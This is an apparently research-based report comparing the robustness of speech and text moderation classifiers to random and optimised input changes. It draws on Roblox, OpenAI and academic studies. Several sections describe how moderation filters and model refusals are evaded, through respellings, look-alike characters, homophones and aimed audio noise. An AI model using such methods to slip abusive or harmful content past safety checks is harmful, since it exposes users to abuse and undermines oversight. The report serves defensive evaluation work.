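# How Well Speech and Audio Moderation Withstands Random Changes to the Input

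## How machines moderate speech and audio

Audio moderation is the screening of speech and other sound for material that breaks a service's rules, such as insults and threats in a game's voice chat, sexual content in an uploaded clip, or a spoken request to an AI assistant for help with a crime. People once did this work by listening, but there is now too much audio for them to review. Roblox (2025) reports that users of its online platform, where people build games and play them together, exchanged an average of 1.1 million hours of voice a day in 28 languages. Listening to one day of that audio would take about 137,000 people a full eight-hour shift.

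Software does the first check, and often the only one. It makes different mistakes from a tired listener. For instance, text classifiers often fail on misspelt insults that any reader would still recognise, even when the misspellings are random. Small random changes to a sound, such as a little noise or a slightly faster voice, may defeat audio moderation in the same way, but this depends a good deal on what the software takes as input.

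### From sound to numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a changing voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Many speech models are designed for single-channel audio at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), so three seconds of speech becomes a list of 48,000 numbers. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz recording contains nothing above 8 kHz, but speech remains intelligible.

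Some models take that list directly as input. Others first convert it into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. On a plot with time running left to right, vowels appear as stacks of horizontal stripes and an "s" as a smudge near the top. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses settings common in speech work. The software cuts the sound into 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes each frame's energy in 80 frequency bands. The bands are closer together at low frequencies, where human hearing separates pitches better. The three-second insult becomes about 300 columns of 80 numbers.

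Neither form contains anything like a letter. A typo changes one character and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, whereas a faint hiss slightly changes nearly all 48,000 samples. The service may also resample or compress the sound before the model receives it. These steps, called the input path, also change the numbers.

### One insult, three designs

Suppose a player says to another, in a sneering voice, "Nobody wants you here, you clown."

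A transcription-based filter uses a speech recogniser, a model that turns speech into text, and then passes the text to a classifier or a word list. A word list catches the clip only if it contains "clown". A trained text classifier is more likely to catch it, because the sentence as a whole resembles bullying. The transcript leaves out the sneer, the volume of the voice and any other sounds in the recording, so the filter depends entirely on the words and on the recogniser getting them right. The advantage of transcription is that the operator can reuse text-moderation tools that took years to build, and a human reviewer can read the transcript.

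*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compared four toxicity detectors on 1,954 English and Spanish clips. One detector received both the sound and a transcript, and a nearly identical one received only the transcript, which loses the speaker's tone. The version with sound raised fewer false alarms on clips that mentioned women, Black people or Muslims, and none on clips that human annotators could not settle as toxic or not. However, it also had the lowest F1 of the four (a score that combines how much toxic speech a detector catches with how often its flags are correct), and an ordinary text classifier also raised no false alarms on the unsettled clips. The annotators had to correct 21% of the transcripts, but the corrections improved the text-based detectors only marginally. The study is evidence that access to sound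 can reduce false alarms, but not that it helps detectors catch more abuse.

Transcription also takes time, since a recogniser of this kind writes its text piece by piece. Ranjan and colleagues, who work for the voice-AI company Emvo, built a model that can label a clip with or without transcribing it. On a mid-tier graphics card, the label alone took 90–120 milliseconds, and the label plus transcript took 280–350. On a laptop processor, the times were 250–300 and 600–700 milliseconds. The company took these measurements itself and they favour its design, but one would expect transcription to add time.

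A direct audio classifier scores sound without first transcribing it. A neural network called an encoder turns the samples or the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, a further step pools them into one vector, and a final layer gives a score for each kind of violation. A spoken insult might score 0.8 for harassment and 0.1 for profanity. The input includes tone, volume and non-speech sounds such as screams or blaring music, but whether the classifier uses them depends on its training. Because there is no transcript to read, a reviewer who wants to know why the classifier flagged a clip has to listen to it.

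The third design uses an audio-language model, a generative model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. The operator gives it the clip and the written rules and asks whether the clip breaks them. For the insult, it might answer that the speaker is demeaning another player, and in principle it can use the words, the sneer and the background noise together. The operator can also change the rules without training anything. Delay is the likely weakness, because the model has to generate its answer one piece at a time. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, but that figure is for conversation, and judging a clip against a long policy could take longer. Operators have published little about using this design live.

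### Roblox's voice classifiers

Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes the best-documented case of direct classification. The company started with almost no human-labelled recordings, so it built a pipeline to label voice chat automatically. The pipeline split the audio at silences, transcribed each piece with an open-source recogniser, and ran the company's existing text filter on the transcript. Roblox judged this pipeline too slow and expensive to run on all its voice traffic. It used the labels to train a small network that works on the sound alone, and kept the scarcer human labels for evaluation.

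Engineers chose a 15-second window because 75% of utterances are shorter than that. They then tried three versions. All three used WavLM, an open speech encoder, and the third also used Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser.

| Version | Training audio | Parameters | Computing time per second of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, fine-tuned | 2,300 hours | 96 million | 102 ms |
| Smaller WavLM-type network, trained from scratch | 7,071 hours | 52 million | 83 ms |
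| Small network trained to imitate a larger Whisper-based one | 4,080 hours | 48 million | 50 ms |

At 50 milliseconds per second of sound, processing a full window takes three quarters of a second. Most of the delay for a long utterance would come from waiting for the player to finish talking.

Roblox took its training labels from a text filter, so if the filter passed the words "nice work, really", the clip was labelled "no violation" even if the tone was venomous. Training on such labels does little to make a classifier sensitive to tone. Toxicity depends on volume and tone as well as on words, as *Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning* (Nandwana, He and colleagues, 2024) notes. But *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024), also from Roblox, found that the classifiers rely mostly on meaning. Liu and colleagues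 trained a classifier to move its internal vector for a clip towards the vector that a text model gives the clip's transcript, and away from those of other transcripts. In use the classifier still received only sound. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking violating clips above the rest, rose from 66 to 77 for racist speech and from 37 to 41 for bullying.

Profanity, by contrast, scored 94 before any of this. Part of the gap is an artefact, since average precision tends to be higher for common categories, and profanity took up 316 of the 493 hours of English test audio, against 73 for bullying. But Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a difference between violations that depend on a keyword and those that depend on meaning. The clown insult is in the second, harder group. A change that blurs the words should therefore also weaken a direct audio classifier, even though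 the classifier never produces a transcript in which the error would show.

In 2024 Roblox added a voice-activity detector that passed only audio containing human speech to the classifier. This cut the workload by about 10% and helped with noisy microphones, but a blast of noise with no voice in it would never reach the classifier. The third open version of the model, from 2026, has a category for disruptive audio, but Roblox left it out of the published evaluation.

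Roblox may not rely on direct classification alone today. PYMNTS's trade-press article *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time* reports that the company transcribes voice chat before classifying it, which contradicts Roblox's own 2024 account. Roblox may have changed or combined its methods since then, or the article may mistakenly describe the labelling pipeline as the live system.

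### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every clip that scores above it. A harmful clip that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless clip that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so judging a classifier requires both figures. Researchers usually report recall, the share of harmful clips that the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged clips that are harmful.

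Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a recall of 61% for the third open model, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless clips raise a false alarm. This average weights each language by its use in Roblox voice chat. Recall is 75.2% in Polish, 67.9% in English and 29.5% in Czech. The English recall and precision (68.5%) are consistent with a test set in which about 3% of clips contain abuse. Out of 1,000 clips from such a set, 31 would be abusive. The model would flag 21 of them, miss 10, and raise about 10 false alarms among the other 969.

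Roblox's internal system handles 10,000 requests a second at peak. If nearly all are harmless, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean close to 100 wrong flags every second, so ten misses in 31 may be acceptable if it keeps false alarms down. Roblox therefore began with what it called conservative thresholds, and it still reported 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech after it started notifying offenders.

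A classifier's measured accuracy depends as much on the test set as on the threshold. The 2024 classifier scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. That test used English clips with a high rate of violations, like those in abuse reports, and Roblox warned that the result would not carry over directly to ordinary chat. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) gives a recall of 30.9% for the first open release and 59.1% for the second.

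All these misses occurred on unaltered clips, which complicates any test of altered ones. If a tester added noise to a random batch of abusive English clips and counted all that passed, they would wrongly blame the noise for the roughly one third that would have passed anyway. It is fairer to start with clips that the filter flagged before the alteration and measure the share that pass afterwards, which is the miss rate. This rate depends on how far above the threshold the clips originally scored. With a threshold of 0.5, noise that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.85 does not change the outcome, but noise that lowers a score from 0.55 to 0.45 causes a miss.

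### A filter's miss and a model's failure to refuse

A moderation classifier labels content, whereas developers train a generative model that answers speech to decline harmful requests. Researchers who test the safety of voice systems often test these refusals instead of a filter. A filter that misses a harmful clip lets it pass as acceptable, while a model that fails to refuse produces a harmful answer itself. A test of refusals would not cover the clown insult, because the player is talking to another player and not requesting anything.

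Noise can raise a filter's miss rate while lowering an assistant's rate of harmful answers. For example, static may leave a spoken request for help with a burglary clear enough for a person to follow but not for the software. The filter finds nothing harmful in the garbled transcript, which is a miss. The assistant asks the speaker to repeat the question, which a tester would score as safe. The assistant fails only if it recovers the request from the noise and complies with it. Its rate of harmful answers therefore cannot be used to estimate a filter's miss rate.

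OpenAI used both defences for GPT-4o, which handles text, sound and images in a single neural network. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for the model, the company trained GPT-4o to refuse and also ran an existing moderation classifier over transcripts of the user's and the model's speech, blocking the output if either contained harmful language. This filter relied on transcripts even though GPT-4o itself did not need them. Because a transcript can't show whether the model's voice has changed, OpenAI also built a classifier that analyses the sound itself. It checks while the model is speaking that its voice still matches the approved preset.

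OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech to see whether the model's refusals carried over from text to audio. In the PDF of the card, the model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers in text and 0.93 in audio. In the web version, which OpenAI dates to the same day, the scores are 0.99 and 1.0. In both versions, the model did about as well on spoken requests as on written ones. OpenAI cautioned that synthetic speech may not represent background noise, cross-talk or the varied intonation of real users.

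The card has one short passage on noise. OpenAI "saw anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness" with poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes, and similar decreases when something interrupted the model as it spoke. The company did not specify whether the refusals or the transcript filter had weakened. The observation deserves some weight because it comes from people with full access to the system, but they gave no figures from which to calculate a rate.

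OpenAI's later documents are less specific about the filter. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor live voice sessions and can halt them, but doesn't specify whether they work from a transcript or from the sound. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the successors to the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, doesn't specify this either. It describes a system that checks input and output during the call and can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. Testers tried "audio-specific perturbations" on these models, but with the surrounding protections switched off, so they were testing the models' own refusals. OpenAI reports that follow-up rounds found its fixes robust, but gives no separate result for altered audio. On recordings from real users, chosen because the older models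 had handled them poorly, the main new model scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour against 0.74 for its predecessor. That is a large improvement in the model's answers, but the card gives no miss rate for the checks around the model, with or without noise.

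## What small changes to spelling do to text classifiers

Anyone who sees "develpoment" in an email knows the writer meant "development." Misspellings are harder for a text classifier to handle because it processes text in pieces larger than single letters, and one wrong letter can change several of those pieces at once.

### How a text model splits words

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector it learned in training. To apply what it has learned about a word, including whether people use it as an insult, the model depends on receiving the word's usual tokens.

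Developers build the vocabulary from a large body of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The vocabulary therefore depends on the text used to build it. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built from carefully edited prose.

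"Development" is common enough to have its own token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows what becomes of it after one small slip:

| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| development | development |
| develpoment (two letters swapped) | de + vel + p + oment |
| develoment (one letter missing) | de + vel + oment |
| develfopment (one letter added) | dev + elf + op + ment |

None of these fragments means anything like "development", and one is the unrelated word "elf". A fragment with its own meaning can also mislead the model. BERT, a Google language model that many toxicity classifiers build on, splits "natuee" (a typo for "nature") into "nat", "ue" and "e". *Noisy Text Data* (2020) notes that "nat" has an unrelated meaning, so the vectors for the three fragments together don't approximate the vector for "nature". The model may still recover the word from its context, but this is harder than recognizing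 the correct spelling.

Look-alike characters cause the same problem with even less visible change. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on most screens, but computers store them as different characters. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the tokens that the tokeniser produces. It also defeats a plain word list, which catches only exact matches.

Some tokenisers handle small changes to text better than others. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, training data and starting weights, so that only the tokeniser differed. They gave the models easy sentences to complete, such as "The capital of France is", first in standard form and then with changes written by native speakers of five languages. Two unconventional tokenisers did substantially better than the usual kind. One of them, ByT5's, treats every byte as a token, so a changed spelling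 can't break up a long familiar token. All 14 models did poorly with unusual Unicode formatting. The study tested sentence completion rather than abuse detection, but it isolates the effect of tokenisation better than a comparison of commercial classifiers, which also differ in other ways.

### How far accuracy falls

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of toxicity detectors. It covers nine: Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service, five open classifiers, and two general language models that were asked whether a text was toxic. The texts came from Jigsaw, a large public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Half of the texts used in the test were toxic, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers altered both the toxic and the non-toxic texts in nine ways: six change characters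 inside words, one swaps words or phrases for abbreviations, and two add text around the comment without changing its spelling.

Averaged over the nine, each detector's accuracy fell by between 10.41 and 44.54 percentage points. Five of the detectors show the range (all figures are percentages, and the last two columns give accuracy after the change):

| Detector | Unaltered text | Altered text, average | Swapped letters | Look-alike characters |
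|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 87.37 | 64.73 | 70.48 | 64.84 |
| OpenAI moderation | 83.57 | 62.53 | 61.13 | 50.77 |
| ChatGPT | 82.59 | 61.21 | 61.05 | 76.43 |
| Llama 3 | 84.91 | 40.37 | 38.18 | 42.66 |
| ToxBERT | 72.09 | 61.69 | 58.81 | 53.55 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored 91.65% on the comments chosen for the look-alike test, but only 50.77% once the look-alikes were in place, which is barely better than chance. It stayed above 80% on the two changes that only add text. ChatGPT coped fairly well with look-alikes but fell to exactly 50% when random harmless words came before the comment. The moderation service was therefore weak against spelling changes in particular, much more so than ChatGPT, a general language model from the same company.

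Llama 3's score falls the most, to 40%. A detector that flagged nothing would still score 50% on this set, so missed abuse can't account for the whole fall. Llama 3 must also have misclassified many harmless comments or given answers that the scoring didn't accept.

All these falls look bigger than an ordinary typo would cause because of how Kang and colleagues built the test. They used lists of swear words and Perspective's own scores to pick words that contributed to toxicity, then altered those words. If a detector still classified the altered text correctly, they altered it again, and they included only texts that it had misclassified. The results therefore show how detectors perform on changes that have already worked once, but a comparison with random noise in a recording would require the chance that a change will work.

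More recent figures for the commercial services are hard to find. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for nine existing detectors, but for seven of them the scores match those of 2024 to within a hundredth of a point, so they are almost certainly the old measurements. The two new entries, the open detectors Paradetox and DeTox, average 55.79% and 58.48% on altered text.

ContiGuard, the group's own classifier, averages 86.47%, 3% below its score on ordinary text. It learns the nine kinds of change one after another, helped by a language model that suggests what the altered text may mean. Much of the gain may come from training on altered text. In the 2024 experiments, a BERT classifier trained on all nine kinds at once reached 86.35%. Another, trained only on repeated letters, scored 83.93% on repeated letters and about 50% on every other kind. Developers can therefore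 correct the weakness for changes they anticipate, but less well for new ones.

Newer language models seem to be less affected by spelling changes. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a translation test in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient to misspellings as humans. The most recent evidence on moderation is in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on comments with characters rebuilt from their visible components or from similar-looking symbols. Two annotators could still recover the original character 99% of the time. The share of harmful comments that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and false alarms rose by 4.7. These effects are much smaller than those from 2024, but the language, models and selection of texts all differ, so it is unclear how much of the difference is progress.

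In the same test, overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, yet the models kept just 75.7% of the decisions they had originally got right. The altered characters must also have turned many wrong decisions into right ones, which offset most of the losses in the average. Some of the comments whose verdicts changed may be borderline, since human annotators often disagreed on the labels before reconciling them. A tester who compares only overall accuracy before and after will overlook most of the newly missed abuse. In audio tests, the miss rate avoids this problem.

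### Random typos and chosen disguises

Nearly all of these changes were deliberate. Researchers either put them in the words that most influenced the result or kept the ones that worked. A typo in a random word does less harm, and *Adv-BERT* (2020) shows how much less. BERT correctly labeled 92.9% of clean sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell to 91.7% with one typo in the least influential word, 86.1% with one in a random word, and 69.0% with one in the most influential word.

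The researchers found the influential words using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the output, so the typo that lowered accuracy by 24 points was an optimised perturbation. A random typo lowered it by seven points, presumably because most random typos fall on words that hardly affect the output and only a few fall on an influential one. The gap narrows with more typos. With five, accuracy was 60.8% for random positions and 53.6% for chosen ones. From seven typos onwards, which few people would call a small change to a sentence, the random ones did more damage.

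These tests covered sentiment, not abuse, but the position of a change matters for detecting abuse too. Wang and colleagues found that disguising the insult, threat or target of a comment hurt the models' performance more than disguising only the words around it.

Toxicity studies that describe their changes as random usually randomize how a word is altered, not which word is altered. For *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020), Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos compiled a list of words associated with toxicity from public comments, without access to any of the classifiers they would test, and then chose at random how to disguise each listed word. BERT's recall on Wikipedia comments fell from 0.914 to 0.597, which means that it now missed at least a third of the toxic comments it had caught before. Misspelling accounts for only part of the drop, because the researchers also appended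 repeated pieces of harmless text. People still found the altered comments offensive. Ten raters gave 800 ratings, and they did not rate the altered versions as significantly less toxic.

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose both the characters and their positions uniformly at random, but they gave each prompt 25 tries and tested whether models refused, not whether a filter flagged the text.

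For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) collected respellings that users had actually written on social media and applied one to the most important word of each comment. Crowd workers then removed the implausible ones, which left 1,339 comments, all toxic. With the threshold at 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the comments in clean form and 67.2% with the respelling, so it missed at least 17% of those it had previously flagged. A BERT classifier caught 55.7% of the altered comments. In *ContiGuard*, Kang and colleagues describe their own changes as extreme and those of *NoisyHate* as milder, which seems right.

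Ye and colleagues also retested some older attacks on Perspective. In studies from 2017 to 2019, small respellings had cut the scores of four sentences from 0.79–0.92 to 0.07–0.27. By 2022, the same altered sentences scored 0.55–0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught all four. Four sentences are a small sample, but the change suggests that a service's published failure rate may not stay accurate.

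Mild changes sometimes fail to get spam past a classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small student study, applied a fixed series of digit-for-letter swaps, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase to a handful of spam messages. None of the messages shown went from spam to non-spam, and one that the classifier had originally missed became detectable after the character swaps. The study is too small to yield a rate, but it illustrates that a change made without reference to the model can raise a score as well as lower it.

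The seven-point loss from one random typo is a fairer comparison with random noise in a recording than the 20- or 40-point drops in the 2024 test. However, the seven-point figure comes from an old model and a different task. None of these studies measured how one uniformly random typo affects a current toxicity filter.

### Why a misspelling cannot pass through a microphone

In a game's text chat, the player from the earlier example could type "clown" with a zero in place of the "o". This is impossible in voice chat because the spelling can't be heard. The speech recogniser outputs "clown" because it was trained on transcripts in ordinary spelling. The same applies to Cyrillic letters, stray full stops and capitals in the middle of a word. Some transcription services can replace swear words with asterisks, which would disguise them from a text filter, but the operator controls that option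 and has good reason to leave it off.

This follows from how recognisers work, not from an experiment, so the other changes may include exceptions. With swapped or missing letters, the speaker can say the intended word, which changes nothing, or pronounce the typo as written, which changes the pronunciation. Repeated letters roughly correspond to a drawn-out vowel, but a recogniser will most likely write the word normally. Abbreviations survive if the speaker says the letters one by one, and added text survives because it consists of words. However, both change what the speaker says, and a random change to sound is supposed to leave the words alone.

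A user could also paste misspelt text into a speech synthesiser and upload the audio. The filter would still receive only sound, so a misspelling could affect it only by changing the pronunciation.

The respellings people invent to hide a word are especially unlikely to work in speech, because many of them sound like the original when read aloud. Ye and colleagues found their respellings with an algorithm that groups words by sound as well as by spelling.

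Chinese is the extreme case. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) describes a data set that replaces toxic phrases with emoji or with characters pronounced the same way, and reports that many leading language models detected few of the altered phrases. Because a phrase and its homophone sound the same, a speech recogniser has to use context to choose which one to write. It will probably pick the ordinary phrase usually, but if it picks the harmless homophone, the transcript will hide the toxic phrase even though the speaker did nothing to disguise it.

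A transcription-based filter is therefore safe from misspellings that users type, even if its text classifier handles them badly. The failure rates for altered text can't be applied to it.

### What could play the same part in sound

A misspelling defeats a text classifier because readers barely notice it, while the model's input changes abruptly. People can easily follow speech through a good deal of hiss and traffic, but this noise is less likely to change a model's input abruptly. A little more hiss changes the numbers only slightly and removes no familiar token. Ordinary recordings also contain noise, so a model trained on them will have been exposed to some of it. By contrast, Kurita and colleagues point out that the comments in their data came from places without a toxicity filter, where users had no reason to disguise anything, so their classifiers had little chance to learn about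 disguises. These points suggest, but don't prove, that a small random change to sound does less damage than one to spelling.

The most obvious counterpart to a random typo is acoustic noise, such as hiss, hum, echo or a television in the next room. It affects all three filter designs. Unlike a random typo, steady noise always affects the word that matters, but it distorts each word only slightly, and the rest of the sentence helps a recogniser guess an unclear word.

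Altered pronunciation is closer to a misspelling, because it can affect a single word. A speaker may drop a consonant or shift a vowel, and an unfamiliar accent can have the same effect unintentionally. Slurring only the insult is a deliberate disguise, like the respellings in *NoisyHate*. The random version is a change of speed or pitch that software applies to the whole clip, regardless of the words.

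In a transcription-based filter, noise or pronunciation can lead the recogniser to write the wrong word. If "clown" comes out as "crown", the text classifier receives a correctly spelt, familiar word, and the insult becomes almost a compliment. Training on misspellings does not prepare a classifier for this, and a spelling corrector would not help either. The best of the four correctors that Ye and colleagues tried repaired 75.5% of the human respellings, but "crown" contains no misspelling to repair. Their instructions to the crowd workers give "dawn" for "damn" as an example of a change that people are unlikely to write, though a speech recogniser could quite easily produce it.

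## Random and optimised changes to sound

To compare how hiss and a change of speed affect a filter, a tester has to state how large each change is, and the usual measures give different answers. Size alone also does not determine the damage, because noise computed to mislead a model can do far more harm than random noise of the same loudness.

### Three ways to measure a change

Most studies report the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the change. Power is the average of the squared samples, and the change is the altered clip minus the original, sample by sample. *SirenAttack* (2019), an early study of attacks on speech systems, gives the standard formula:

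signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power ÷ noise power)

A larger figure means a smaller change. Each 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by 10. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so multiplying the amplitude ratio by 10 takes 20 dB.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Speech power ÷ noise power | Speech amplitude ÷ noise amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 15 dB | 32 | 5.6 |
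| 20 dB | 100 | 10 |
| 27 dB | about 500 | 22 |
| 49 dB | about 80,000 | about 280 |

*SirenAttack* cites a recording-industry rule that the signal-to-noise ratio must be at least 20 dB for noise to be imperceptible, but this rule is not safe to rely on. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) cites the same threshold, yet listeners who compared its original and altered music clips noticed a difference, on average, in every pair. Most of them described a small background noise that did not change the genre they heard. The study also prints the decibel formula with a multiplier of 20 instead of 10. If the formula uses a ratio of powers, the study's 20 dB would be 10 dB by the standard formula, so decibel figures from different studies are not always comparable.

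The second measure is the largest change to any single sample. If samples run from −1 to 1, a limit of 0.01 means that none may change by more than 0.01. This also limits the average power of the noise, since the average of the squares can't exceed the largest square. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore set a separate limit for each clip to keep the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 27 dB. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the limit is about 0.0045. A limit on average power doesn't limit the largest change in the same way, because a click can change one sample by a large amount and still add very little average power.

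Finally, a tester can ask listeners to rate how similar two clips sound, pick out the original or write down the words they hear. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) calls human perception the most direct measure. It is also the slowest, which is presumably why many studies use a formula instead.

### A speed change breaks the formulas

A change that listeners barely notice can have a worse signal-to-noise ratio than loud noise. If software speeds up "Nobody wants you here, you clown" by 1%, few listeners would notice. But half a second into the clip, the faster voice is 5 milliseconds ahead of the original. A vowel in a deep voice repeats about every 10 milliseconds, so the peaks of one version now line up with the troughs of the other, and some samples change by twice their own value. Over the whole clip, the difference between the two versions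 has about twice the power of the speech, as it would for two unrelated recordings of equal loudness. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB, whereas adding noise as loud as the voice gives 0 dB. Flipping the sign of every sample lowers the ratio further, to −6 dB, even though the result sounds identical to the original.

The formulas can also make a serious change look tiny. If an editing error removes the "t" from "can't", the speaker seems to say the opposite of what they meant. The missing burst of sound is short and quiet, so the signal-to-noise ratio over a five-second clip stays high.

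*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) measured this disagreement. Thirty students compared 90 altered clips with their originals and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the speakers sounded. A third of the clips had plain noise, a third had environmental sounds such as wind or engines, and the rest had altered pitch or pace. The table gives the correlation between the ratings and each measure. A measure that matched the ratings perfectly would have a correlation of −1 in the first column, where a bigger change should lower the rating, and 1 in the second.

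| Kind of change | Largest sample change | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| Environmental sound | −0.54 | 0.23 |
| Altered pitch or pace | 0.07 | −0.10 |

Neither formula was useful for predicting the students' ratings of clips with altered pitch or pace. The figure of 0.25 for plain noise is odd, because the average ratings for noisy clips rose steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio. These figures are rough because there were only 30 clips of each kind. The students also judged whether the speaker sounded the same, and a deeper voice can sound like someone else's even when every word is clear.

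For moderation, a change to a clip can be audible as long as it preserves the content, so that listeners hear the same words and would give the same label. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners judged 82% of the original clips to be clean, compared with 36% of the clips in which the researchers had hidden the noise where louder speech masks it, and between 2% and 14% of the clips from the other attacks. The listeners could still transcribe the words correctly under every attack. A study of hidden noise could count most of these clips as failures, but a moderation filter ought to label them correctly because the speech is still intelligible.

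Masking hides noise less well when the noise also has to survive echo. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners heard a difference between the original and altered clips 95% of the time without masking and 71% of the time with it.

Researchers handle this in several ways. *Dompteur* (2021), on a speech recogniser built to force attacks into the audible range, treats its signal-to-noise figures as a rough approximation and adds listening tests. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), at least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips so the researchers could check formulas against human judgement. Nafez and colleagues computed an intelligibility estimate instead. Their altered speech at 27 dB scored 0.97 out of 1, and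 they describe the noise as a steady hiss that a listener might just hear in the pauses. The estimate is weaker evidence than a human listener's transcript, but it is easy to believe because the noise had one five-hundredth of the speech's power.

### Why random noise is weak

A very simple classifier might multiply each sample of a clip by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. Someone who wants to lower the score with as little noise as possible should change every sample in the direction that lowers the score, with the largest changes where the weights are largest in magnitude. Random noise changes some samples in the direction that lowers the score and others in the direction that raises it, so most of the effects cancel.

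The size of the gap can be calculated by treating a clip of d samples as a point in d dimensions and the noise as a vector of fixed length r. If the weights form a vector of length W, the best-aimed noise changes the score by r × W. Noise in a random direction changes it by r × W × u, where u is the component of a random unit vector along the weights. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. The size of u is therefore typically about 1/√d, and u is equally likely to be positive or negative.

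Five seconds of sound at 16 kHz has 80,000 samples. Noise optimised to change the filter's score moves it about √80,000, or 283, times as far as random noise of the same power, a difference of 49 dB. For a three-second clip the factor is 219, or 47 dB. Suppose that optimised noise 49 dB below the voice, far too faint to hear in most recordings, is just enough to push a five-second insult below the filter's threshold. Random noise would have to be as loud as the voice to move the score as far, and half the time it would raise the score instead of lowering it.

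*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers like the one above. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to classifiers with gently curved boundaries and added a case between random and best-aimed noise, in which the attacker draws m random directions and looks for the best combination of them. The gap then shrinks from √d to √(d/m). With 1% of the directions (800 of 80,000), the attacker needs only 10 times the amplitude of the best-aimed noise. Searching a small share of the directions therefore recovers much of the advantage of aiming, and a test that combines random changes with any feedback from the model no longer measures the effect of random noise.

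In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared random and optimised noise at equal energy on HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder. The word error rate was 9.8% with random noise and 192.8% with optimised noise. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. The researchers then shifted the optimised noise in time, which kept its loudness and mix of frequencies but broke its alignment with the speech. The error rate dropped to 13.9%, so nearly all the damage had come from the alignment.

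The same study tested nine speech recognisers with random noise. At about 15 dB, which people can hear plainly, the average word error rate on one English data set rose from 2.5% to 3.4%. The error rate of GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, a commercial recogniser from OpenAI, rose much more, from 2.2% to 6.7% on the same clips and from 3.0% to 15.1% on a Chinese set. The error rate of Doubao, a commercial Chinese recogniser, hardly changed on either set. Random noise does less damage than aimed noise, but an operator can't assume it is harmless for a particular recogniser.

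### Where the argument stops working

Real speech models are not linear. Their scores behave as if they were over a small enough region, but nobody can say in advance how small that region has to be. For purely random noise, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary to be almost flat, with a radius of curvature at least 5d times the clip's distance from the boundary, or 400,000 times for five seconds of sound. Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates fitted deep image classifiers well, so the estimates may hold even where the theorem's conditions are not met. But this may not carry over to speech recognisers, which output a sequence of words, each dependent on earlier ones, rather than a single label.

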